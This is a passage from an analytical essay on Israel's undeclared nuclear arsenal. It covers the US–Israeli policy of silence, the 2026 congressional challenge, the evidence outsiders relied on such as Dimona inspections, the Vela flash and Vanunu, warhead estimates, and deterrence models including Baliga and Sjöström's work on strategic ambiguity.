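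The policy of silence is fragile because it depends on each new American president, which would explain why Israel keeps asking for reassurance. Samuel Lewis, a former American ambassador to Israel, said in 2010 that Israeli worries about the understanding peak whenever the administration changes. Even a minor remark can provoke them. In May 2009 Rose Gottemoeller, an American arms-control official, named Israel among the countries that the United States wanted to see in the NPT. She was restating the old American aim of universal membership, but diplomats had considered it a faux pas to mention Israel by name. In July 2010, after further Israeli complaints, Obama said publicly that there was "no change in U.S. policy".

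Israelis learned about promises made to their country from Entous's article in an American magazine. Cohen (2018), in *Time for Israel to Drop Nuclear Ambiguity*, thought Entous had done them a favour, since their own government classifies nearly everything about its nuclear diplomacy.

### Olmert in 2006 and Eliyahu in 2023

Two Israeli politicians have come close to acknowledging the arsenal in public. One was Ehud Olmert, who as prime minister in December 2006 listed Israel alongside the United States, France and Russia as countries with nuclear weapons, during an interview about Iran's nuclear ambitions. The list appears in *'Israel's' Secret 90-Warhead Nuclear Arsenal Revealed*, a summary of the 2026 survey in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Al-Ahed News, an outlet hostile to Israel. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms-control scholar more sympathetic to Israel, wrote at the time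 on his blog, Arms Control Wonk, that Olmert had gone beyond the usual pledge and "in effect" confirmed that Israel had the bomb. Olmert's spokeswoman denied that he had meant to say so, and he returned to the pledge.

The second case involved a much more junior politician. On 5 November 2023, a month into the war in Gaza, a radio interviewer asked the heritage minister, Amichai Eliyahu, about dropping a nuclear bomb on the territory. "That's one way," he replied, according to *Gaza, Hiroshima and the Nuclear Arsenal Israel Will Not Acknowledge* (2026). Netanyahu disavowed the remark and suspended him from cabinet meetings, and Eliyahu then said he had meant it metaphorically. He sat in neither the war cabinet nor the security cabinet and had no authority over nuclear weapons. Horovitz, in *Israel has some 90 nuclear bombs*, writes that Eliyahu "seemingly admitted" the capability, and adds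 that Tally Gotliv, a member of parliament, had made similar comments a few weeks earlier.

Neither remark counted as a declaration, but for different reasons. Olmert had the authority to acknowledge the arsenal, but he only mentioned Israel in passing in a list of nuclear states, so his office could treat the remark as a slip. Eliyahu's remark was harder to dismiss that way, but he did not speak for the government on the subject. Netanyahu could also reject the idea of a nuclear strike on Gaza without discussing whether Israel had nuclear weapons.

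The retractions did not have to be convincing, because other governments, above all the American one, wanted a way to carry on as if nothing had happened. Olmert's denial gave them one, although it probably made no foreign intelligence service less sure about Dimona. If Washington had decided to treat Olmert's list as an official statement, his spokeswoman could have done little about it.

### The challenge of 2026

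American politicians rarely questioned any of this in public until the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026. On 4 May, thirty House Democrats led by Joaquin Castro of Texas wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio asking for information about Israel's nuclear capabilities. Castro sits on the Foreign Affairs and Intelligence Committees. The Arms Control Association's *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons* notes that the other signatories included Don Beyer and John Garamendi, who chair the congressional working group on nuclear weapons and arms control.

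The lawmakers objected that American forces were fighting a war beside Israel while Washington refused to discuss Israel's possible nuclear weapons. They did not believe Congress had received the information it needed about the risk of nuclear escalation or about plans for it. They also noted that the United States openly acknowledges the nuclear weapons of Britain, France, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and wanted "the same standard of transparency" for Israel. They doubted that Washington could have a coherent policy on Iran's or Saudi Arabia's nuclear plans without it, according to the release from Joaquin Castro's office, *Congressman Castro Leads Group of 30 Lawmakers in Demanding End to Ambiguity* (2026).

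But even in this letter, the signatories wrote of a "potential" nuclear weapons programme, not quite making the acknowledgement they were asking the executive branch to make.

The State Department replied on 1 June that its longstanding policy, under both parties, was not to comment publicly on "specific platforms and postures". It referred the lawmakers to the Israeli government for questions about Israel's capabilities. Castro called this "bizarre". Israel's policy is also not to answer such questions.

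Two days later Rubio appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Castro asked him whether Israel had nuclear weapons. "I think most of the world assesses that they do," Rubio said. He added that Israel had never publicly acknowledged this and that the United States did not publicly discuss it either, which he called "a feature of our foreign policy". Castro said he was shocked that the government would not try to learn Israel's red lines for using the weapons. Rubio called the request fair and suggested that lawmakers could get a fuller answer in a classified setting (see also Aydogan, 2026, for the Turkish agency Anadolu).

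CNN called Rubio's statement perhaps the frankest public assessment any American diplomat has given. Rubio was frank about the policy, but he attributed the claim about the weapons themselves to foreigners, as the Israeli censor requires journalists to do. He said what "most of the world" believes without saying what his own government knows.

The exchange has not changed the official position so far. In *Castro Demands Answers from Secretary Rubio on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities*, Joaquin Castro's office welcomed the offer of a briefing. But in November Castro still told CNN that the policy had "become reckless and dangerous", and a State Department spokesman gave CNN the same line about platforms and postures. The White House and the Israeli prime minister's office did not answer CNN's questions. However, members of Congress now ask about the arsenal on the record, and a secretary of state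 has now described the silence as a deliberate policy.

### What would end the opacity

Rabin told the Americans in 1968 that introducing a nuclear weapon meant testing it or officially acknowledging it in public, and later cases help show what counts as official. The clearest example would be an Israeli prime minister deliberately saying that Israel had nuclear weapons and standing by the statement. A formal cabinet statement or a published nuclear doctrine would also count. A statement by a minister without responsibility for the weapons would not count on its own, and even a prime minister's remark probably would not if his office withdrew it at once.

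An American acknowledgement would have to be a statement about the present by someone entitled to speak for the administration, since the release of the 1974 estimate, an official document that confirmed the weapons, did not end the policy. Rubio would have come very close if he had said "we assess" instead of "most of the world assesses". An acknowledgement would break the American half of the arrangement and could raise the question of whether American law still allowed aid to Israel. The Israeli government could still refuse to confirm or deny that it has the weapons. Its opacity would then continue in the strict sense, but without the American protection it has had since 1969.

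Cohen sees a range of options between the present silence and full acknowledgement. In 2010 he suggested that Israel start with a small step, in consultation with Washington, by relaxing the censorship of press reports while keeping the ban on official acknowledgement. This could work if the censor stopped reviewing such reports altogether, because an unattributed claim would then no longer look officially approved. An Israeli newspaper could state on its own authority that Israel has nuclear weapons, and the government would still not have acknowledged them.

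## How outsiders came to believe in the arsenal

Neither Israel nor the United States would say that the weapons existed, so everyone else had to judge from other evidence. Over about thirty years, this came to include aerial photographs, inspectors' reports, leaked intelligence, a strange satellite reading and the account of a technician who had worked at Dimona. American intelligence agencies saw most of it long before the public did. It is harder to establish what Israel's enemies knew, and when.

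### The discovery and inspection of Dimona

American U-2 spy planes photographed the excavation at Dimona in 1958, but officials in Washington did not work out what it was until late 1960. Henry Gomberg, a nuclear scientist at the University of Michigan, came back from Israel that autumn and told them the Israelis were secretly building a large reactor with French help. On 8 December the intelligence agencies judged in a special estimate that producing plutonium for weapons was at least one of the site's main purposes. In a review the following month, they found that they could have recognised the site earlier from information they already had.

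The story reached the newspapers within days. On 21 December Ben-Gurion told the Knesset, Israel's parliament, that the country was building a 24-megawatt research reactor in the Negev desert to serve industry, agriculture, medicine and science. This was Israel's first public admission that the reactor existed. He said reports of a bomb were untrue, and he did not mention a reprocessing plant, which would have been much harder to explain as civilian research.

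Kennedy wanted American experts to see the site. Two scientists from the US Atomic Energy Commission toured it in May 1961 and left satisfied, and Ben-Gurion told Kennedy soon afterwards he could share their findings with other governments. American diplomats later used the results of such visits to reassure Nasser. In 1963 Kennedy warned that American support for Israel was at risk without regular visits, and Eshkol agreed to them. American teams went almost every year from 1964 to 1969 and reported no weapons work.

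The Americans were guests rather than inspectors. Their hosts decided when they came and what they saw, and usually gave them a single day. The Israelis did not show them the underground reprocessing plant. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in *The Samson Option* (1991) that the Israelis had bricked up the lifts to the underground floors and built a false control room, though he relied heavily on unnamed sources.

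The visits left a false impression in Cairo and in Washington, where the State Department's Near East bureau still doubted at the end of 1967 that Israel had a weapons programme. Burr and Cohen called their 2020 study of the 1964 and 1965 visits *Duplicity and self-deception*, which implies that the Americans were partly to blame.

### American leaks and the 1974 estimate

The CIA drew on other information and reached a different view. Carl Duckett, its head of science and technology, later testified that he had drafted an estimate in 1968 concluding that Israel had nuclear weapons. By his account, CIA director Richard Helms took the estimate to President Johnson, who told Helms not to show it to anyone else.

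The secret lasted about two years. On 18 July 1970, shortly after Helms had briefed a Senate committee, Hedrick Smith reported in *The New York Times* that the American government was basing its policy on the assumption that Israel either had a bomb or could quickly assemble one. Anyone in Cairo or Damascus could now read this, but the article revealed little about the government's reasons.

In August 1974, the agencies wrote in their estimate that they believed Israel had already produced nuclear weapons. They cited its acquisition of large quantities of uranium, partly by clandestine means, its ambiguous work on uranium enrichment, and its expensive missile programme, designed to carry nuclear warheads. Each of these has another possible explanation, but it is difficult to think of an innocent one that covers all three. The estimate became public in 1978.

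One suspected source of uranium was the United States. In an appendix to SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, specialists from the International Panel on Fissile Materials write that Israel may have illicitly obtained about 300 kg of weapon-grade uranium there in or before 1965. That would be enough for roughly eleven bombs, assuming each needs 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount international inspectors treat as a significant quantity.

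In December 1974 Israel's president, Ephraim Katzir, told visiting journalists that Israel had developed a nuclear "potential", which could mean a bomb or only the ability to build one. In March 1976 Duckett told a private gathering that Israel had ten to twenty weapons ready for use, and the press soon reported the remark. Smith's article, the 1974 estimate and Duckett's remark were closer to one piece of evidence than three, because they were all based on the same American intelligence.

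### The flash of September 1979

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere flashes twice. After the first flash, the shock wave heats the surrounding air until the air hides the fireball. The light brightens again once the air cools enough to become transparent. The United States built its Vela satellites to detect this pattern. They had recorded 41 double flashes before September 1979, by the usual count, and other evidence had confirmed each one as a nuclear test.

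On 22 September 1979, a Vela satellite recorded a flash from somewhere between southern Africa and Antarctica. According to NTI, the staff of the National Security Council, the White House's foreign-policy office, wrote a memorandum a month later titled "South Atlantic Nuclear Event". Dilawar writes in *The only mystery about Israel's nukes is when they might be used* that American intelligence took the flash for an Israeli test conducted with South African help. This probably overstates how much the agencies agreed. They were more confident that there had been an explosion than they were about who was responsible.

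President Jimmy Carter's science adviser asked a panel of outside scientists to examine the data. They found that the satellite's two light sensors had recorded the second flash differently, in a way that was hard to reconcile with a distant explosion. In 1980 they concluded that the signal was probably not nuclear, and suggested that a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight. American aircraft had also searched for radioactive debris and found none.

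Others in the government disagreed, including scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory, who thought underwater microphones had picked up sound from an explosion. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a weapon. In *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2018), Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright combined the underwater recordings with reports of radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep and argued that the explosion was real.

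The evidence now seems to favor an explosion over a meteoroid, but the evidence that Israel was responsible is more circumstantial. South Africa's later disclosures suggest that it had no device ready that September, so suspicion usually falls on Israel, but nobody has published direct evidence of an Israeli test. If the event was an Israeli test, it showed that at least one Israeli design worked. No other evidence from before 1986 bears directly on whether Israel's designs worked.

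### Vanunu's photographs and figures

Mordechai Vanunu worked at Dimona for about eight years and smuggled in a camera before he left in 1985. His photographs, around sixty in all, showed the underground complex where workers separated plutonium and shaped it into weapon parts, including control panels and what he said was a model of a warhead. The *Sunday Times* of London asked the American bomb designer Theodore Taylor and the British nuclear physicist Frank Barnaby to examine his material, and both found it credible. Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Rome and took him to Israel a few days before the newspaper published its article on 5 October 1986.

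His most important figure was the plant's output, about 40 kg of plutonium a year. It surprised people because it implied that the reactor ran at more than five times the 24 megawatts Ben-Gurion had announced. A reactor like Dimona's makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. At that rough rate, running at 24 megawatts for 300 days a year would yield about 7 kg, enough for one or two weapons, while making 40 kg would require more than 130 megawatts. Horovitz recalls that the *Sunday Times* concluded Israel had more than 100 warheads.

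Unlike the leaks, Vanunu's evidence did not depend on the CIA. He had seen the plant himself, and his photographs could be checked against his descriptions. But his production figure should not be projected over the reactor's whole life. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that Israel had about 870 kg of plutonium at the start of 2025, or 1,150 kg if it had never used the reactor to make anything else. Over some sixty years, those totals average only 15 to 19 kg a year. Either the reactor ran much harder in Vanunu's time than in most other periods, or he overestimated.

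### What leaders in the region believed

Kristensen and Norris (2014) write in *Israeli nuclear weapons, 2014* that Israel's nuclear arsenal is "generally accepted by friend and foe alike". This fairly summarizes what governments say, but public statements are poor evidence of what hostile governments believe. A hostile government can call Israel a nuclear power to justify its own weapons or accuse the West of a double standard, whether or not it believes the claim. Private remarks are better evidence, and so are decisions that would have been damaging if the leader was wrong about the arsenal.

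The clearest public evidence of Egypt's views is from the 1960s. Two days after Ben-Gurion's speech in December 1960, Nasser said that Egypt would attack the source of the danger if Israel were making a bomb, and he threatened preventive war again in 1966. Both threats were about a bomb he feared Israel would build, so they don't show that he thought it already had one. Egypt signed the NPT in 1968 but withheld ratification until 1981, largely because of Israel. The delay could reflect a growing belief that Israel had the bomb, but it could also have been ordinary bargaining.

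The best evidence comes from Iraq, because American forces captured many of its government's records and recordings in 2003. Hal Brands and David Palkki used them in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), which quotes Saddam Hussein, then the country's second most powerful man, speaking at a military university in 1978. He predicted that Israel would threaten to use an atomic bomb if Arab armies advanced, and said that the Arabs would have to stop unless they had one too. He was describing a future war to Iraqi officers, so he had less reason to exaggerate for foreigners. His remarks suggest that he took the arsenal as fact at least eight years before Vanunu's disclosures.

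The public evidence for Syria is later and weaker. In January 2004 President Bashar al-Assad told *The Daily Telegraph* that Syria would give up chemical and biological weapons only if Israel gave up its undeclared nuclear arsenal, but this position was convenient for him. His government was also secretly building a facility that Israel bombed in 2007 and that international inspectors later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. A leader who believed in Israel's arsenal might well want a reactor, but he could also want one for other reasons.

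For decades, Iranian leaders have spoken of Israel's bomb as a fact. In a sermon in December 2001, the former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani talked about what would change if Muslims also had the weapons Israel possessed. Colin Powell, a former American secretary of state, wrote in a private email in 2015 that "the boys in Tehran" knew Israel had 200 weapons. The email is evidence of what Powell believed, but he was guessing about what Tehran knew.

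Iranian state media add little evidence about the arsenal. *Satellite imagery shows intensified Israeli work at nuclear bomb site in Dimona* (2025) refers to Israel's "widely believed status as the only entity possessing nuclear bombs" in West Asia. The wording closely follows a sentence in the Associated Press's *Construction intensifies at Israel's suspected nuclear site*, with "state" changed to "entity". The Iranian editors were repeating an American news agency and may have had no information of their own.

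### Adding the evidence up

An invented example helps to show how several inconclusive clues can produce near-certainty. Suppose that an adversary starts by thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that Israel has working weapons. Call this probability *p*. The odds are then 1 to 4. For each new piece of evidence, the adversary asks how much likelier it would be if the weapons existed than if they did not, and multiplies the odds by that number:

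new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the weapons exist ÷ chance of the evidence if they do not)

| Evidence (invented numbers) | Multiply by | Odds | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| A large, secret reactor | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| A leaked foreign estimate | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| An insider with photographs | 10 | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| The non-introduction pledge | 1 | 30 to 1 | 97% |

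Israel's pledge not to introduce nuclear weapons is not evidence of whether it has them, because an Israeli government would give the pledge either way. Iranian claims about the Israeli bomb are little evidence to a third country, since Iran would make them whether or not the bomb existed. Israel's refusal to say that "not introducing" nuclear weapons meant not possessing them is stronger evidence that it has them, because a government without any could more easily have made that promise.

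Multiplying the numbers in this way assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that if the adversary already knew whether the weapons existed, learning about one piece would not help it predict the others. Real evidence is often not independent. If the leaked estimate rested entirely on the same photographs of the reactor, it would add nothing, and the adversary should finish at odds of 10 to 1, or 91 per cent. That probability is still high because the insider's evidence is so strong, but treating a series of leaks from one agency as independent could badly mislead someone.

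The same reasoning applies to the American visits to Dimona. Suppose a team was certain to report no weapons work if there was none, and had a 90 per cent chance of reporting the same if the Israelis were hiding it. A clean report should then lower *p* only from 20 per cent to about 18. Officials who found such a report much more reassuring than that were assuming that the team would have found a hidden plant.

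Two governments could read the same newspapers in 1986 and reasonably disagree about how likely Israel was to have nuclear weapons, because the conclusion also depends on the starting belief. An adversary who began at 1 per cent would reach only about 55 per cent on the same three pieces of evidence, while one who began at 50 per cent would pass 99 per cent.

### From plutonium to warheads

Specialists are much surer that Israel has nuclear weapons than of how many it has. To estimate the number, they usually start with Israel's stock of plutonium. In *Israeli nuclear forces*, from SIPRI's 2024 yearbook, Kristensen and Korda put that stock at 750 to 1,110 kg at the start of 2023. That would be enough for 187 to 277 weapons at about 4 kg each, but they estimated that Israel had about 90.

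Newer figures leave a similar gap. Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle published an update in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 10 November 2026, and The National and several Israeli outlets summarised it.

| Estimate | Plutonium | Per weapon | Most weapons possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI 2024, for the start of 2023 | 750–1,110 kg | 4 kg | 187–277 |
| SIPRI 2026, for the start of 2025 | 770–970 kg | 4 kg | 192–242 |
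| *Bulletin* 2026, for the start of 2025 | 800–1,000 kg | 4–5 kg | 160–250 |

The calculation for SIPRI 2026 uses the panel's 870 kg, give or take 100 kg, and the same 4 kg per weapon. The panel's plutonium figures include the material already in weapons, so all three results are upper limits for the whole arsenal. Horovitz instead writes that Israel could build "another" 160 to 250 bombs on top of its 90.

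Ninety warheads would contain 360 to 450 kg of plutonium, leaving about half the stock, or somewhat more, outside warheads. ynet's *מבנה עגול חדש בדימונה* (2026), which the Israeli censor cleared, gives the fullest account of the American researchers' reasons. They think that Israel keeps some plutonium as a strategic reserve, has a limited number of aircraft and missiles to carry warheads, and does not need more warheads for its purposes.

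Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, may set another limit. A small amount in the core of a "boosted" weapon makes the explosion stronger, and Kristensen and Korda assume that Israel's warheads are boosted. Israel can make tritium at Dimona, but doing so uses neutrons that could have produced plutonium. Half of the tritium decays about every twelve years, so Israel has to keep replacing it.

The figure of 90 comes largely from counting what could carry the warheads. Kristensen and Korda assign 30 bombs to aircraft, 50 warheads to Jericho missiles and 10 to submarines. Each number is an estimate. Satellite photographs of the missile base at Sdot Micha, for example, show what appear to be 23 caves with two entrances each. If each cave holds two launchers, the base has room for 46. The number for submarines is more doubtful, because Germany, which built them, has denied that they can carry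 nuclear warheads.

This method is more careful than simply dividing the amount of plutonium by 4, but it could still be wrong by a good deal. The true number would be higher if, for example, Israel had given more of its F-16s a nuclear role or stored spare warheads. Kristensen and Norris estimated about 80 in 2014, and the figure has hardly changed since. That may mean the arsenal is stable, or only that researchers have had little new information about it. Much higher estimates still circulate. In 2007 the Federation of American Scientists found a range of 70 to 400, but Shetty (2025), in *Construction Detected at Israeli Nuclear Weapons Site*, thinks the low end is more likely.

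### New construction at Dimona

The International Panel on Fissile Materials revealed in February 2021 that Israel was digging a large hole at Dimona. It thought the work had started in 2018 or 2019. Experts cited in Arms Control Association's *New Work Underway at Israeli Nuclear Site* did not believe Israel was then using the old reactor to make material for a bigger arsenal. Israel National News' *Study* reports that the project has since become the largest there in decades, with an excavation several storeys deep and access tunnels near the reactor.

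Photographs from 5 July 2025 showed thick concrete retaining walls and several underground floors. The Associated Press showed them to seven experts, who all thought the construction was connected with nuclear weapons. Three thought it was a new heavy-water reactor, the type Israel already uses to make plutonium. Jeffrey Lewis, one of the seven, argued from the building's location and size that it was "probably a reactor", but admitted that the evidence was circumstantial.

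The main reason to doubt that the building is a reactor is that it has no containment dome, the thick shell that usually encloses one. JNS's *Satellite images reveal new reactor at Dimona nuclear research center* notes that the Israelis could still add a dome, or might have chosen a design that does not need one. The Associated Press also says the building could be a plant for assembling weapons. In 2026 a circular structure about as wide as the existing reactor appeared, but Kristensen and Knight-Boyle warn that it might be a storage tank.

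Israel has reason to want a new reactor. The present one started up in the early 1960s with a design life of about 40 years, and officials have reportedly said they want to run it until 2040. In 2016 scientists at Dimona reported 1,537 defects in it, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Iranian missiles hit Dimona*. Israel would have trouble buying a replacement abroad because exporters restrict nuclear sales to countries outside the NPT.

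A new reactor would not necessarily mean a larger arsenal. If the estimates are right, Israel already has enough plutonium to double its number of warheads. But it cannot stockpile tritium indefinitely, so it would need a source of neutrons just to keep boosted weapons working. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle also think that Israel is still making warheads only to replace old ones. The building's purpose may become clearer once it is finished, because a reactor of any size must shed a great deal of heat, and cooling equipment is hard to hide from satellites.

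## How an undeclared weapon can deter

The usual objection to a secret deterrent is that nobody can fear a weapon they have never heard of. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if the Americans attack, but has not told them about it, so the machine does nothing to stop an American general from ordering an attack. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, the political scientists Green and Long (2017) treat the film's joke as a real problem for any military power that relies on secrecy.

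Israel has never declared its nuclear arsenal, but its adversaries learned about it anyway. Whether this knowledge was enough to deter them depends on what an attacker has to believe to be deterred, and on which of those beliefs an official statement would change.

### What an attacker has to believe

The standard account comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). He argued that a threat of violence influences people only if they expect the violence and can avoid it by behaving differently. They have to know what would bring it on and have some assurance that it will not come anyway.

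Schelling did not think a threat had to be spoken. When American troops took Mexico City in 1847, he wrote, they did not need to describe what they could do to it, because the Mexican government had already seen them bombard Vera Cruz.

In the next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling distinguished threats that people believe without being told from threats that take work to make credible. Few people doubt that a country would fight for its own territory, so that threat is credible "even if unspoken". A promise to fight for another country's territory is much harder to make convincing. He illustrated the importance of perceived will with a character from Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who walks past the London police with explosives in his pocket. The explosives protect him only because of "the belief those people have in my will to use the means".

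To be deterred, an attacker must believe that the weapon exists, that its owner would use it in response to the particular attack being considered, and that the harm would be great. Henry Kissinger made a similar point in 1960, when he described deterrence as capability multiplied by will multiplied by the opponent's belief in both (Holmes 2020, *Article Review 145*). Because the terms are multiplied, there is no deterrence if any one of them is zero.

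The same idea gives a simple condition. A threat deters an attack when

p × u × L > G

As before, *p* is the probability the attacker assigns to the arsenal existing. The attacker also estimates *u*, the chance that the owner, if it has the weapons, would use them in response to an attack of that severity. The attacker would lose *L* if the owner used them, and would gain *G* from the attack after its ordinary costs. Suppose *G* is 10 and *L* is 1,000.

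| Attack (invented numbers) | u | Belief needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens the state's survival | 0.5 | Above 2% |
| Serious, but the state would survive | 0.02 | Above 50% |
| Limited | 0.001 | No belief is high enough |

Even a faint suspicion is enough to deter an attack on the state's survival, because a 2 per cent chance that the weapons exist already brings the attacker's expected loss up to 10. For the limited attack, the expected loss is only 1 even if the attacker is certain the weapons exist. The attacker goes ahead because it does not expect a nuclear response to a raid.

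Keeping G at 10 for every attack makes deterrence look easier than it is, since an enemy presumably gains more from destroying a state than from raiding it. If G were 100 for an attack meant to destroy the state, the belief needed to deter it would rise to 20 per cent. Most governments' belief that Israel had nuclear weapons was well above that level by the late 1980s.

A bare declaration that the weapons exist raises only *p*. For an adversary who is already 95 per cent sure, it raises the expected loss from the most severe attack from 475 to 500, which does not change a decision about a gain of 10. The weapons deter any attack for which *u* is above about 1.05 per cent when the adversary is 95 per cent sure, and above 1 per cent when the adversary is certain, so a declaration would matter only for attacks between those two thresholds. It would matter far more if few people suspected the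 owner. At a belief of 10 per cent, *u* has to exceed 10 per cent, so a declaration would extend deterrence to attacks for which *u* is between 1 and 10 per cent.

Deterrence by an undeclared weapon assumes an adversary who weighs gains against losses. A leader willing to accept his country's destruction would not be deterred, even if the weapon were announced.

### When suspicion invites an attack

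An adversary may also attack because of the weapon. A preventive attack is meant to destroy a rival's capability before it matures, and it pays when

p × e × D > C + p × u × L

The left side is the expected benefit of the strike, where *e* is the chance that it succeeds and *D* is the future harm it would avert. On the right, *C* is the ordinary cost of attacking, which the attacker incurs whether or not there was anything to destroy. The last term is retaliation. Here *p* is the belief that there is a programme worth striking, and *u* covers both the chance that some weapons survive the strike and the chance that the owner uses them.

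With e = 0.5, D = 200 and C = 50, the benefit is 100 if the attacker is certain the programme exists, and it falls in proportion to the attacker's doubt.

| Expected retaliation, u × L | Suspicion that makes a preventive attack pay |
|---|---|
| 0 (the owner cannot yet retaliate) | Above 50% |
| 30 | Above about 71% |
| 50 or more | No level |

Suspicion therefore endangers an owner that cannot yet retaliate, though the same suspicion would protect it later. Israel was in that position for much of the 1960s, when Nasser twice threatened to attack if it was making a bomb. Silence helped at that stage because it created doubt. Once u × L has reached 80, even an adversary who is certain about the programme stands to lose 130 and gain 100 by attacking.

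The owner could lose that safety if the adversary acquired better bombs and intelligence. If *e* rose to 0.9 while expected retaliation stayed at 80, the adversary would again have reason to attack once its suspicion exceeded 50 per cent. In practice, a better strike would probably also destroy more of the weapons and so reduce the retaliation. An owner in this position would gain more from submarines or hardened shelters than from an announcement, provided the adversary knew about them.

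### Private knowledge and public acknowledgement

Whether Israel admits to having nuclear weapons matters even if nearly everyone already believes it has them, because rulers have to answer to other people.

An Arab president may be privately certain that Israel has the bomb, and most of his citizens may think so too. While Israel says nothing, he can call the reports unproven or change the subject, and his generals and opponents cannot easily force him to respond. If Israel's prime minister announced the bomb on television, everyone would know about it and know that everyone else knew. People would ask the president what he intended to do, and saying nothing would look like acceptance.

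Deterrence depends on what a rival president believes when he considers an attack, but the pressure on him to build his own bomb depends much more on what he has to admit in public. A state that keeps its weapon undeclared can therefore retain most of its deterrence while giving rivals less reason to respond. Kissinger reasoned similarly in 1969, when he worried about Israel's bomb becoming an established international fact.

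E-International Relations gives some evidence that Arab governments thought they would have to respond if Israel openly declared its weapons. In March 2009 the Arab League decided that its members would leave the NPT if Israel did so. Egyptian delegates at international conferences said privately that an open Israeli posture would considerably increase domestic pressure for an Egyptian bomb. Both statements also served Egypt's interests, since they discouraged Israel from declaring. Israel has not declared, so the Arab League's threat has not been tested.

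The essay's other evidence is the reaction to the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998. Other governments had suspected or known about both arsenals for years, but the tests still changed how they regarded the two countries and significantly damaged the NPT. This supports the distinction, but imperfectly, because a test also shows that a design works, which an announcement does not.

If Israel publicly acknowledged its weapons, a ruler who wanted to avoid war with it could tell his army and voters that attacking a declared nuclear power would be suicidal. That argument is awkward to make about a weapon that officially may not exist.

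### Baliga and Sjöström's model

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) uses a mathematical model to show when hiding a capability makes sense. Joel Sobel's 1992 model took each state's strength as given, and weak states gained from doubt while strong ones disliked it. Baliga and Sjöström let the weak state decide whether to arm, which changes who benefits.

In their game, country A is a big power that everyone knows to be armed, and country B is a small one that starts without advanced weapons. They move in this order:

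1. A may send B a message, which costs nothing and commits A to nothing.
2. B decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail.
3. B learns in private whether it succeeded.
4. B admits or refuses inspectors, who never make mistakes.
5. A decides whether to attack.

In the model, A's leader may be a dove, who never attacks; a hawk, who attacks whether or not B is armed; or an opportunist, who attacks only if B seems weak enough. B does not know which. B's leader is usually normal but has a small chance of being "crazy", meaning that he or she values the weapons more highly and is more dangerous with them, perhaps by sharing them with terrorists. Inspectors can find weapons but cannot tell what kind of leader owns them.

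Baliga and Sjöström then look for equilibria, patterns of behaviour in which neither side could do better by changing only its own actions. One is full disclosure, where A always finds out whether B is armed. B then always tries to arm, because opportunists will attack if they discover that it is unarmed.

The other is full ambiguity, in which B never admits inspectors. A cannot rule out that B is armed, so B has some protection even when it is unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt". A normal leader therefore has less reason to buy weapons, and if they are expensive enough he sometimes goes without. But the doubt would vanish if he never armed, so he has to arm some of the time.

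In the model, a B that does have weapons hides them because A would take the revelation as a sign that B's leader was crazy, and might attack for that reason. This depends on A preferring to fight rather than leave a crazy leader with weapons. Baliga and Sjöström find that without that assumption, the only equilibrium is full disclosure.

The following invented figures satisfy the paper's assumptions and illustrate how large the effects can be. A's gain from attacking is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, and A would lose 10 to B's weapons in a war. A loses 1 by leaving an armed B alone if B's leader is normal, and 11 if he is crazy, which has a one in ten chance. B loses 2 if attacked, or 1 if it is armed. A weapons programme costs B 0.2 and succeeds half the time, and the cost of inspections is negligible.

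| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a normal leader tries to arm | 100% | 51% |
| Chance that B ends up armed | 50% | 28% |
| Chance that A attacks if B is armed | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that A attacks if B is unarmed | 50% | 40% |

Ambiguity almost halves the chance that B gets the weapons. It also makes A attack an armed B four times as often, because some opportunists who would have backed off if they saw the weapons risk an attack. Baliga and Sjöström call these attacks "mistakes". In this example, they harm B slightly more than ambiguity otherwise benefits it, so B would be slightly better off if A could see whether it was armed. Hawks and doves on A's side prefer ambiguity because they would act the same either way and would rather face an unarmed B. About one in six of A's possible leaders, all opportunists near the borderline, would prefer to know whether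 B is armed.

With different numbers, every possible leader of A gains from ambiguity. If weapons are so expensive that a normal leader would not seek them even openly, nobody on A's side gains from ambiguity, and the usual argument for inspections is correct.

Allowing messages can produce another equilibrium. Borderline opportunists send a tough message, in effect a demand for inspections, and B responds by trying to arm and showing what it has. Doves and hawks both send a conciliatory message because they want B to stay unarmed. This works only if hawks are rare enough for the conciliatory message to reassure B.

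Israel fits the model awkwardly. A note on a Columbia University seminar where Sjöström presented the paper, *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), calls Israel the particularly puzzling case, because it stays ambiguous even though people generally believe it has the weapons. Deterrence by doubt requires real doubt, so it describes Israel in the early 1960s better than Israel after Vanunu. The paper itself quotes a newspaper's explanation that an explicit Israeli deterrent might invite sanctions or an arms race, but the model's payoffs include neither. They cover only the two countries and their weapons, which leaves out an ally that prefers silence and neighbours with angry publics.

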